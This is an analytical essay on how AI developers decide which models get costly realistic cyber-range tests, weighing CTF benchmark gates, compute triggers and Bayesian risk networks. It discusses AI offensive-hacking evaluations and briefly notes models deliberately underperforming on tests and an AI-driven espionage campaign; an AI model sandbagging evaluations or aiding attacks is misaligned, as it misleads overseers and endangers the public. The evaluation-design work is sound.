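OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's document. Before release, OpenAI runs scalable tests and compares the results with performance levels it set in advance. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but passing them doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers further evidence, including work by human experts and expensive outside evaluations. Its description of the process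 gives no figures for the performance levels.

The main reason to believe the premise is that failures compound. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 50%, the model completes all ten about once in a thousand tries (0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. A model therefore has to be very reliable on single steps to be even moderately reliable on a long attack.

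But the calculation allows the model only one try at each step. If it can try each step three times without being caught, its chance per step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and its chance of completing the whole attack from 0.1% to 26%. The argument is therefore convincing for a model that solves almost nothing, but much weaker for one that solves half the puzzles.

The case for testing in stages also assumes that the steps of a real attack require the same skills as the puzzles and are at least as hard. The Forum acknowledges that testers can choose the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test may still be able to help an attacker in another way. For instance, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need to break any ciphers.

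Even if dangerous hacking requires some CTF skill, it doesn't follow that it requires any particular score. On Cybench, a model that failed every cryptography task but solved all the others would score 60%, so a 65% cut-off would wrongly exclude a highly capable model from the realistic test. To justify a cut-off, a developer has to argue that no dangerous model would score below it on that benchmark. This is a much stronger claim than that hackers need the skills CTFs test.

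Another difficulty is that a test shows only what a model did on one occasion, with one set of tools. OpenAI treats such a result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that these evaluations are meant to establish an upper bound. The objection applies to gates, because a developer that skips a test after a low benchmark score is treating that score as evidence of a limit on what the model can do. The usual answer is to leave a margin. The Forum suggests allowing for later improvements in technique, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. For a gate, that would mean setting the cut-off well below the score expected of a dangerous model and repeating the benchmark when better agent software appears.

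Without the necessity premise, the argument from cost still holds, but a low score no longer rules out dangerous ability. It is statistical evidence, useful to the extent that dangerous models score low less often than harmless ones do. The developer then has to decide how much remaining risk justifies the cost of a test.

### When a realistic test is worth its price

That decision can be written as a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous given that it scored below the cut-off, or P(dangerous | score below cut-off). Let d be the chance that the realistic test detects the danger if it is there, L the loss that detection would avoid, and C the cost of the test.

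If the developer skips the test, its expected loss is p × L. If it runs the test, it pays C and still suffers the loss when the model is dangerous and the test misses it, so its expected loss is C + p × (1 − d) × L. Skipping is cheaper when

p × L < C + p × (1 − d) × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L < C.

A developer should skip the test if it costs more than the value of the harm it would prevent on average. Dividing both sides of the inequality by d × L gives the break-even probability, C/(d × L), above which the developer should run the test.

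L includes only the harm that the developer would prevent if the test revealed the danger, for example by restricting access or adding safeguards. If the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the test showed, L is zero and the test is worthless for this purpose. L is also smaller if attackers can already download an equally capable model.

The following numbers are all invented. Suppose a realistic test costs $0.5 million and detects 80% of dangerous models, and that detecting one avoids an average loss of $50 million. The developer should then test any model whose probability of being dangerous is above the break-even point of 0.5/(0.8 × 50), or 1.25%.

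To find p, the developer needs to know how well the gate sorts models and what share of them are dangerous before anyone looks at the scores (the prior). Suppose 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones reach the cut-off, and the prior is 2%. A group of 1,000 models then contains 20 dangerous ones, of which two score below the cut-off, and 980 harmless ones, of which 686 do. A model below the cut-off therefore has a 2 in 688 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.3%, and the developer should skip the test.

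| Per 1,000 models (invented figures) | Prior of 2% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models below the cut-off | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless models below the cut-off | 686 | 630 |
| Probability that a model below the cut-off is dangerous | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Saved by not testing models below the cut-off | $344 million | $320 million |
| Expected loss that those tests would have avoided | $80 million | $400 million |
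| Better choice below the cut-off | Skip the test | Run the test |

With a prior of 10%, the same benchmark and cut-off lead to the opposite decision. The gate still catches nine out of ten dangerous models, but there are five times as many dangerous models, so it misses five times as many. The decision changes at a prior of about 8%. As models improve and a larger share of them become dangerous, a gate that once saved money starts to cost more than it saves.

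If the prior is below about 0.4%, the realistic test isn't worth running even on a model that reaches the cut-off, because the model is still too unlikely to be dangerous. With these figures, the gate is useful only for priors between roughly 0.4% and 8%, because the score doesn't change what the developer should do outside that range.

The gate's catch rate measures how well the necessity premise holds at the chosen cut-off. If the premise held perfectly, the gate would catch every dangerous model, p would be zero and the developer could skip the test whatever the prior. At a catch rate of 99%, skipping the test is still better if the prior is below 47%. If the gate catches only half of the dangerous models, the developer should test a low scorer even at a prior of 2%. At a catch rate of 30%, dangerous models reach the cut-off no more often than harmless ones, so the score gives no information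 about whether a model is dangerous.

The Forum gives similar advice without the arithmetic. When a model is far from a threshold, a developer can accept a modest rise in benchmark scores without testing in depth, since the model would still be far from the threshold even if the measurement were badly wrong. Near a threshold, a small rise may reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability. The Forum adds that many developers may commit to a fuller assessment after a certain improvement or amount of time, however distant the threshold seems. Such a commitment would stop a company from relying on an old estimate of the prior.

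Priors can also differ between models from the same company. A 2% prior might be reasonable for a small model that resembles several harmless predecessors, but it would be hard to defend for a model that its developer expects to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. The case for a gate is therefore strongest for companies that release many models behind the frontier.

The calculation also changes if a company has only one team of specialists and can't hire another in time. Testing a low scorer then costs more than $0.5 million, because the team has to leave another model untested. If that other model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, testing it would avoid an expected loss of $2 million (5% × 0.8 × $50 million). The company should test the low scorer first only if the low scorer's chance of being dangerous is above 5%. With a fixed team and equally costly tests, the company should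 therefore test the models most likely to be dangerous, and a benchmark helps to rank them.

### Unknown losses and unknown odds

One objection is that nobody knows L or the prior. The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers thresholds based directly on risk hard to apply reliably, because future risks are complex and uncertain. Even the most realistic simulation doesn't solve this problem, since the Forum reports no agreed method for estimating real-world harm from simulation results.

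OpenAI's two frameworks show how wide the range for L could be. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The invented figure of $50 million would be right if each undetected dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion incident that detection would have prevented, or a one in 4,000 chance of causing a $200 billion one. No existing data can distinguish a chance of one in 4,000 from one in 400, but the larger chance would make L ten times as high.

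Supporters of the rule can reply that anyone who sets a testing budget already assumes values for these quantities. A developer that declines to spend $0.5 million on a test is acting as if the test would prevent less than $0.5 million of expected harm. One that tests every model is acting as if the expected benefit always exceeded the cost. Calling the decision expert judgement leaves these assumptions in place and makes them harder for others to question.

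The reply is sound, but it shows only that developers can't avoid making an estimate. It gives them no reason to trust a particular one, and a precise-looking result may rest on a guess. The rule is more useful for checking how far an estimate can move before the decision changes. In the example with a prior of 2%, skipping the test remains the better choice until L exceeds $215 million, a little over four times the assumed value. A developer that considers an L of $500 million plausible should run the test.

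In doubtful cases, the Forum suggests that developers may prefer to test too many models, because missing a harmful ability has worse consequences than running an extra test. This makes more sense as advice about uncertainty than as a general argument for testing, since the rule already accounts for that difference by comparing a $50 million loss with a $0.5 million test. If L is equally likely to be $10 million or $1 billion, its average is $505 million, and the developer should use that average.

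The gate's catch rate is as uncertain as the other figures. Realistic tests on some low scorers could in principle estimate it, and OpenAI intends its deep dives as a check of this sort. But even with a perfect realistic test, a developer would need to examine about 240 low-scoring models and find no dangerous one to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.25% of them are dangerous. After 20 tests with the same result, it could conclude only that the share is below about 14%. No developer has hundreds of comparable models to test, so confidence in a gate has to come mainly from the argument that dangerous models need the skills that CTFs measure.

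## The case for realistic tests on every frontier model

Using benchmark scores to decide which models get realistic tests is safe only if dangerous models can't score low on the benchmark. Some evaluators would rather not rely on that assumption for the strongest models, and would test each of them in a simulated attack regardless of its score on the benchmark's puzzles.

### Who wants to drop the gate

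*AgentCyberRange*, a paper from Fudan University researchers, makes this case most clearly. It calls end-to-end range testing "necessary" for noticing new offensive abilities and recommends that developers include it when they assess a model for release. The test it recommends follows an attack from the break-in at a website to the spread through the network behind it. The paper sets no minimum benchmark score for this testing, which in effect means testing models whatever their scores. It would keep the tests of isolated skills, which it says "remain useful".

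*The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, the testing company that evaluated Beam and GPT-5.2-Codex, similarly describes tests of single tasks as very useful but "insufficient to capture real world attacks". Irregular sells realistic tests to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would benefit if they became standard. The Fudan researchers also have a stake in their own range, although they give it away.

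The UK's AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, supports only part of the argument. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the institute wrote that even expert-level CTFs "only test specific skills in isolation", and it called its first corporate range a first step towards measuring longer attacks. It did not say that every frontier model should take such a test. Ghanem, a staff member, went a little further in his talk on the institute's ranges, though he was not stating its policy. He thought the ranges' biggest benefit was that testers could build copies of the systems they worry about and rely less on proxies.

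The institute's earlier plan made heavier testing depend on the results of lighter tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, set out three tiers. Automated tests came first and took a few days. Concerning or surprising results led to one to two weeks of partly manual testing, and the most serious cases led to several weeks of expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants. AISI called the scheme a work in progress and said it didn't yet know how often the lighter tests would produce false negatives. A cyber range that runs without human help could arguably belong in the first tier, so the plan doesn't settle whether AISI would wait for concerning or surprising results before using one.

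### Planning, persistence and the choice of path

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its users want to know about. Supporters of universal range testing argue that CTFs lack it, because a real attacker has to make many decisions that a puzzle's designer has already made for the player.

One task in *AgentCyberRange* requires the attacker to take over the server that hosts a company's wiki, find login details there for the company's code store, read another application's source code and discover a new flaw in it. A CTF could test any of these steps separately, but it would have to give the player the wiki page or the source code, which would reveal where to look. The agents that reached the wiki never searched it properly, and none finished the task. Agents must also decide which targets to leave alone, because 113 of the collection's 156 internal machines are decoys.

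Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models in late 2025 had trouble keeping to a plan over thousands of actions, remembering the network's layout and what they had already tried, and giving up a strategy that had failed. They wrote the next command well but were bad at deciding what it should achieve.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex averaged about 80% on isolated tasks in exploiting flaws and attacking networks but completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, showed technical depth on isolated tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three did better on the scenarios, where GLM-5.2 often started well but never finished one. A developer that saw only the results of the isolated tasks might have judged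 all four models about equally dangerous.

This evidence shows that a benchmark can't replace a range, but it doesn't show that a gate would miss a dangerous model. GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-5.2 were both better at single tasks than at whole attacks, so they would have scored above a moderate cut-off and gone on to the range, where testers would have discovered the weakness. To show that a gate would miss a dangerous model, critics need one that does badly on single tasks but well in a range, and Irregular's reports contain no such case.

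Irregular claims that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk", but the failures it lists suggest the opposite. A model that can perform every step but can't combine them is less dangerous than you would expect from its task scores. The claim would be true of a model with mediocre technical skills and good judgement, such as one that looks for carelessly stored passwords instead of exploiting flaws. AISI's finding that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity is some reason to take this possibility seriously. AISI concluded that a low score in one area isn't enough to judge how much the model could help in another.

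### How CyScenarioBench turns an incident into a test

Irregular designed its own scenarios to test the decisions that puzzles leave out. *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company starts with a real intrusion and works out what the attackers decided at each point, what limited their choices and what the victim's systems looked like. It turns this into an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and a branch for each way of reaching it. Irregular labels each step with the skills it requires and the conditions that must already hold. It then builds a new simulated organisation around the tree, with its own machines and layout, so that a model can't succeed by repeating what it has read about the incident.

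These organisations have internal wikis, outdated systems, configuration mistakes and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Some have simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, and whose wariness depends on their jobs. In some scenarios the model has to find login details in a meeting recording. Irregular can test a single task, one branch of the tree or a full campaign with several possible routes.

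A flag shows only whether the model reached the goal. CyScenarioBench is also meant to score whether the model chose sensible branches, kept to the limits it was given and recovered when its assumptions about the network proved wrong. The hypothetical runs below show what these scores would add.

| What the model does | Score with a flag | What CyScenarioBench could also record |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to enter the first machine and gives up | 0 | Poor troubleshooting |
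| Takes over four machines, then keeps attacking one that leads nowhere | 0 | Wrong choice of branch, dead-end plan |
| Tries to log in with a password it never found | 0 | An impossible step |
| Reaches the goal but breaks a rule against setting off alarms | 1 | Failure to keep to a constraint |

The second model in the table is probably much closer to a successful attack than the first, and a developer would want to know that. But Irregular's reports on individual models mainly give success rates and a general description of weaknesses, so outsiders can't make this comparison. Irregular also acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and that the benchmark doesn't fully cover several models working together. Irregular keeps its scenarios private to prevent contamination, which also prevents other researchers from checking them.

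Detailed scoring doesn't require a range, either. Ghanem points out that testers can divide a CTF into checkpoints or have software review the agent's log. A realistic test can also end with a flag, as the challenges do in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a newer benchmark built on real systems. CyScenarioBench differs from a CTF mostly in its environment, which has false trails and long chains of interdependent steps.

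### Thresholds that describe whole attacks

The second argument starts from the developers' own safety frameworks. Meta, for instance, has a threshold for the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. A company that says its model can't do this should first have had the model attempt it. AISI aims for something similar in principle, which is to match its tests to particular ways a model could cause harm and to define in advance which results would count as reaching a threshold.

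The argument works well for Meta's threshold but less well for some others. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, doesn't require a model to move through a network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the High rating as a cautious stance that may be triggered by "canary thresholds", which are early signs that a model could remove obstacles to larger operations. By that description, OpenAI doesn't have to wait for a completed attack before it adds safeguards.

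Amazon and Microsoft define their thresholds partly by how much a model helps a person of limited skill. A range in which the model works alone doesn't measure this. For example, AISI tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest range, but did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A realistic test of that help would be a controlled trial with human participants. If evidence always had to match the wording of the threshold, these companies would need such a trial for every frontier model, which is far more than the Fudan researchers or Irregular ask for.

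The argument from wording gives a developer good reason to run a range test before declaring a strong model safe, but much less reason to run one on a model that fails almost every puzzle.

### The missing baseline

Suppose that for two years, a developer's models all score too low to trigger realistic tests. Then one scores high enough, and in the test it takes control of half the machines on the range. The developer can't tell whether the previous model would have taken control of a tenth of them or nearly half, so it has little idea how soon a later model will take control of them all. The Fudan researchers similarly think new dangers are hard to notice early because developers don't routinely test frontier systems in realistic conditions.

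AISI's results on Zero Energy show why testing a weaker model can be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models tested, never solved the range. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time they finished a run. Without Sol's failures, the Astra models' success might only have meant that the range was easy.

A late start matters more when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). If a developer started to build such a range only when a model cleared the gate, then at that rate the newest models could handle tasks about twice as long by the time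 the range was ready.

A developer that uses a gate can still recover the baseline if it keeps its old models and runs them on the range after a new one passes. But it would lose the early warning. To avoid that, it could build the range in advance and occasionally test a model that scored below the cut-off, which takes less work than testing every model.

Cheap tests can also show a trend. AISI's doubling time comes from its suite of narrow tasks, not from its ranges. Supporters of range testing can reply that this trend was a poor guide to the models that mattered most, since AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded it. But AISI saw the jump on the narrow tasks too, so a developer relying on them would at least have known that something had changed.

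A realistic test can fail to provide a useful baseline if it is too hard. No model tested had solved any of Irregular's scenarios when the company announced them, and scores of zero don't show whether models are getting closer. Scores have since risen quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved seven of 11 scenarios at least once, and the company later reported nine of 10 for GPT-6 Astra. A gate would probably still have captured the initial zero. GPT-5.2-Codex was already good enough at isolated tasks to pass a moderate cut-off, so the developer would have tested it on the scenarios.

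AISI scores models on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, by how many of the 32 steps they complete. This partly avoids the problem of zeros, because weak models that can't finish the attack still get scores that a developer can compare.

### Deciding which models are at the frontier

A rule that every frontier model must be tested on a cyber range exempts small and weak models, so it needs another gate to decide which models count as frontier. In its first year, AISI chose systems that it expected to match or surpass the best general abilities, using training compute as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. A modest model with special training in hacking is one example.

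The Fudan researchers and Irregular also use the word "frontier" without defining it precisely. The Fudan researchers apply it to all six systems they tested, although the best solved about five times as many of the web tasks, on average, as the weakest.

If "frontier" means close to the best current model, a model can stop counting as frontier when a better one appears, even though its abilities are still dangerous. Open models also soon match those abilities. AISI found in internal tests in 2025 that open models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and that the gap later narrowed. It also tests open models on its ranges, which suggests that it doesn't limit realistic tests to the leading models.

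Supporters of universal testing could reply that general ability or training computation is still a better trigger than a CTF score. A developer can estimate either one before the model is finished, which leaves time to prepare the range. The estimate also doesn't depend on how many of the CTF puzzles involve cryptography. Once a range exists, the computing cost of using it can be small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so a developer could afford to set a low threshold and test more models, if it had enough specialists to maintain the range and study the results.

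A fixed capability threshold would solve the problem of the frontier moving. For example, developers could run realistic tests on every model at least as capable as the weakest one known to have completed a realistic attack. But to find out whether a new model is that capable without running it on the range, they would need a cheaper test with a cut-off score.

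## The case for triggers other than a benchmark score

A developer has inexpensive ways other than hacking puzzles to decide whether a model needs a realistic test. Before any testing, it knows, for example, how much computing power it used to train the model and how long ago it last tested a similar one. It can also study how attackers work and where a model would help them most. Most people who favour such triggers still want benchmarks, but they don't want the score on one suite alone to determine whether a realistic test takes place.

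### Compute, elapsed time and a reference model

Training compute is the easiest of these signals to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes two ways to work it out. The more precise way is to calculate it from the details of the model's design and training. The quicker way is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and by the peak speed of each chip. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second could do at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, so this estimate is too high, but it can show which models need the precise calculation.

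According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers don't assess models for dangerous abilities if they were trained with less than a set amount of compute. These developers make an exception for models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

A fixed compute floor also goes out of date as training methods improve. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations produces a model as capable as one that previously took 1.2 × 10^26. Developers therefore also consider improvements in design and whether the model is a major launch in their most capable product line.

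A model trained with more compute isn't always more dangerous, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute only as a first signal, followed by a comparison with a reference model that the developer has already assessed. To make the comparison fair, the developer has to test both models at a similar stage of development and prompt them in the same way. It also has to check that a low score doesn't come from a model refusing to answer or deliberately doing badly.

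If the new model scores consistently lower than a reference model that was safe without special protections, the developer can stop testing. If the two score about the same and the reference model was safe only because of its protections, the new model needs the same protections. If the new model scores higher, it needs further tests if it may be close to a capability threshold.

This comparison still relies on benchmark scores, so it is a capability gate whose cut-off is another model's performance. It has two advantages over a Cybench cut-off. The developer can use several tests of general skill, so a weakness in cryptography matters less, and doesn't have to name the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

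Developers should compare each new model with the last one that took the realistic test, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a developer tests one model on a cyber range, and each of the next five models is only slightly better than the one before. If it compares each model only with its predecessor, it will never run the range again, even though the fifth model might be far better than the one it tested. Some changes may not show up in benchmark scores at all. The Forum's examples are computer use and extended reasoning, which may need a separate assessment even if the model does worse on older benchmarks.

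Developers can cover part of this gap by running a fuller assessment after a set period, whatever the scores, as Microsoft promised to do every six months in its 2025 framework. The right interval depends on how fast new models improve. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and almost six in a year. Testing only once a year would be hard to defend at that rate. For the most expensive studies, the Forum suggests periodically testing representative models and applying the results to similar ones.

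The Forum recommends using cumulative evidence from several kinds of test to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It lists five abilities to look for: planning attacks, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges or moving through a network, and attacking a hardened target without human help. The model has to do these things significantly better than other available resources.

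A decision to run one more test needs less evidence, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. Suppose a compute floor catches 80% of dangerous models and a reference comparison catches 70%, and their errors are independent. A developer that triggers the range on either signal misses 6% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.3), while one that waits for both misses 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). In practice the errors overlap, since both signals could miss a small model trained specifically for hacking.

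### The expensive steps of an attack

General signals show that a model is stronger, but not whether its strength would help an attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from the attacks instead, and argue that the main danger is a steep fall in their cost. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take specialists months, and that expense keeps most attackers away. A model that makes such a step cheap could change who can attack and how often.

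The team began by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and choosing seven representative types. They compare this collection to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, and they intend to keep updating it in the same way.

Analysts then go through each attack, from the first scouting of the target to the final theft or damage. They estimate how much time, labour and expertise each step takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat on a large scale. They build tests for the bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers up most, and use the results to judge where AI could reduce the time, labour or expertise needed and where defenders should concentrate.

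The time a model saves an attacker could serve as a trigger. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of skilled work, including 60 to find a flaw and 10 to write deceptive emails. A model that writes the emails without human work saves 10 days. A model that halves the time needed to find a flaw saves 30 days, so it is the stronger candidate for a realistic test, even if the first model scores higher on a general benchmark.

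Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges covering scouting, avoiding detection, exploiting flaws and writing malware. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Google has long since replaced, solved 12 of them: both of the simplest, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one. They also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and often left out how attackers hide from defenders and keep their access to a machine. A developer that relies on CTFs could therefore fail to notice that a model makes those steps easy.

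This approach is also biased, because records of how attackers have used AI reflect what earlier models could do and which attempts Google noticed. The team tries to allow for this by including attacks it expects in the future, but choosing them takes judgement. It is also hard to estimate from a test result how much work a model would save an attacker. A model that solves four of 28 medium challenges might save a month of work or none.

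### What a model adds to an attacker's means

The saving also depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and written by Carter Musheno, an intern there, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder whose rungs are money, expertise, staff and access. The attacker may already have some rungs, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A state hacking unit may need only one more, while a novice may need so many that the attack stays out of reach even with an impressive model.

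Musheno therefore wants evaluators to choose a particular harm and attacker, and measure the difference the model makes. They would identify which obstacle the model removes and whether it makes the attack faster, larger, more reliable, harder to detect or less demanding. They would also record what people must still do themselves, and whether defenders gain from the same ability. He recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without the model.

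A single benchmark score can't show how a model's effect differs between novices and experts. Suppose 2% of novices break into a simulated network without the model and 10% with it, while expert teams go from 60% to 65%. The novices gain more, and there are many more of them, but one expert team might do more damage than all the novices combined.

Measuring added risk takes many people, however. A trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Such a trial is one of the expensive tests that a trigger is meant to limit. A developer that wants to use added risk as a trigger therefore has to estimate it from cheaper evidence, which can be misleading.

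Results from biology suggest that AI help with a written task may not carry over to practical work. Musheno reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure.

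The result also depends on what counts as an attacker's existing means. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two baselines. With a fixed baseline, the developer compares every model with the tools available in a particular year. Anthropic at the time used 2023 for its initial assessments. With a moving baseline, the developer compares the model with whatever people can get now. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not make possible.

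The Forum calls the gradual build-up of risk under a moving baseline "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this but may put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict. That disadvantage matters mainly when deciding whether to release a model. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether to test one, because a developer needs to know what its model can do even if a competitor's model can do the same.

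### A network of probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose combining these kinds of evidence with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts already use to study rare accidents such as ship collisions. They object to rules that treat a model as risky above a fixed level of ability and safe below it.

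Each uncertain quantity in the network is a node with several possible states. A node for the quality of AI-written attack code, for example, might have the states "novice", "competent" and "expert", with probabilities that add up to 100%. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Each node with incoming arrows has a table that gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it.

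The figures come from benchmarks, red-teaming, reports on attackers, historical records and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observed cases. Suppose experts expect 30% of attacks to succeed, and the analysts give this estimate the weight of 10 cases, so it counts as three successes in 10 attacks. If one of 20 real attacks then succeeds, the combined estimate is four in 30, or about 13%.

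Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, where the nodes include how convincing AI-written messages are and how well defenders detect them. Their evidence includes an experiment in which automated messages got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages from human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing.

A much smaller network, with invented figures, shows how an update could affect the decision to run a cyber range. Its main node is whether the model can carry out a whole attack, and the starting probability that it can is 10%. A model with this ability has a 10% chance of scoring low on a CTF suite, compared with 70% for a model without it. In a short session with experts, a model with the ability has a 60% chance of moving from one machine to another, compared with 5% for a model without it.

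The model scores low on the CTF suite. The probability that it has the ability falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 1.6%.

The experts then see it move between machines, and the probability rises to

(0.10 × 0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.05) = 16%.

The last node is whether a serious incident follows the release. The probability of an incident is 20% if the model has the ability and anyone can download it, 4% if the model has the ability but the developer restricts access, and 1% if the model lacks the ability.

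| Evidence so far (invented figures) | Model can carry out a whole attack | Serious incident, open release | Serious incident, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Low CTF score | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Low CTF score, but moves between machines | 16% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

Suppose the developer runs the range whenever the chance of a serious incident is above 2%. After the low CTF score, it would skip the range. After the session with experts, it would run the range before an open release but not before a restricted one. If the developer based the decision only on the CTF score, it would ignore both the experts' observation and the type of release.

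The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once you know whether the model has the ability. If they aren't, for instance because both tests used the same agent software, the network needs another node or arrow to represent the connection.

### Legal duties

The law can also influence what a developer tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a review of 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, describes two sets of rules that refer to such frameworks. The EU AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks, and providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models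 they use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear.

Neither duty, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, specifies a hacking test or a score. Their summary doesn't specify which evaluations the Code calls for or when lighter ones are enough, so we can't tell from it how far a signatory may rely on CTFs. Jackson and colleagues interpret SB 53 as requiring developers to set measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk that automatically trigger safeguards and disclosure. Even on that reading, the thresholds don't determine when a developer must run a cyber range.

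Fines for breaking one's own framework also give developers a reason to write vaguely. If a company promised to test a model on a cyber range whenever it solved half of Cybench, it could be fined for not doing so, but it would be much harder to show that it had broken a promise to run further tests "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies use such vague wording for important actions such as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

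Laws can still act as a trigger, as they do in the first stage of Microsoft's framework, where the company uses their scope to decide which models to examine first. But it can't tell from their scope which of those models need a realistic test.

### Estimates that nobody has checked

Critics can object that the more elaborate triggers replace a measured score with guesses. Lowering the starting probability in the invented network from 10% to 2% reduces the final chance of a serious incident after an open release from 4.0% to 1.6%. That is below the 2% limit, so the developer would skip the range test. No existing data can show which starting figure is right.

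Jackson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that nobody has objective data on intolerable risk to validate such a network against, that experts often disagree about theoretical threats, and that companies may exaggerate a threat in industry reports to increase demand. They suggest several checks, including testing whether the network would have predicted known cases such as the 2025 espionage campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work. That check is weaker if the builders already knew about the campaign when they chose the nodes.

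Supporters can reply, as defenders of the cost calculation can, that a benchmark cut-off also rests on such guesses but leaves them unstated. In a network, each assumption has its own number, so an outside expert can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

The reply is right that both methods need estimates, but a Cybench score is much easier to check. If the decision depends on dozens of expert probabilities, a developer under pressure to release a model can adjust a few of them until the result falls below the cut-off, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. A developer using the network still needs a cut-off, such as the 2% in the example, because it has to either run the range or not.

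Training compute and elapsed time need the fewest estimates and are the easiest to verify from a company's records, but they reveal the least about hacking. Attack-chain analysis and probability networks address the hacking threat more directly but are harder to verify. Developers can therefore reasonably let a worrying result from either method trigger a range test on its own, but not let a reassuring result cancel a test required by a time limit or a high benchmark score.

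A developer can also write down its estimates and criteria before it sees the new model's results. The Frontier Model Forum says this practice, called preregistration, helps prevent people from changing the criteria afterwards to suit the outcome. It also says that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so they may have good reasons to depart from the plan. They would have to record each change and the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a framework or weakens it.

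## Whether a low benchmark score rules out danger

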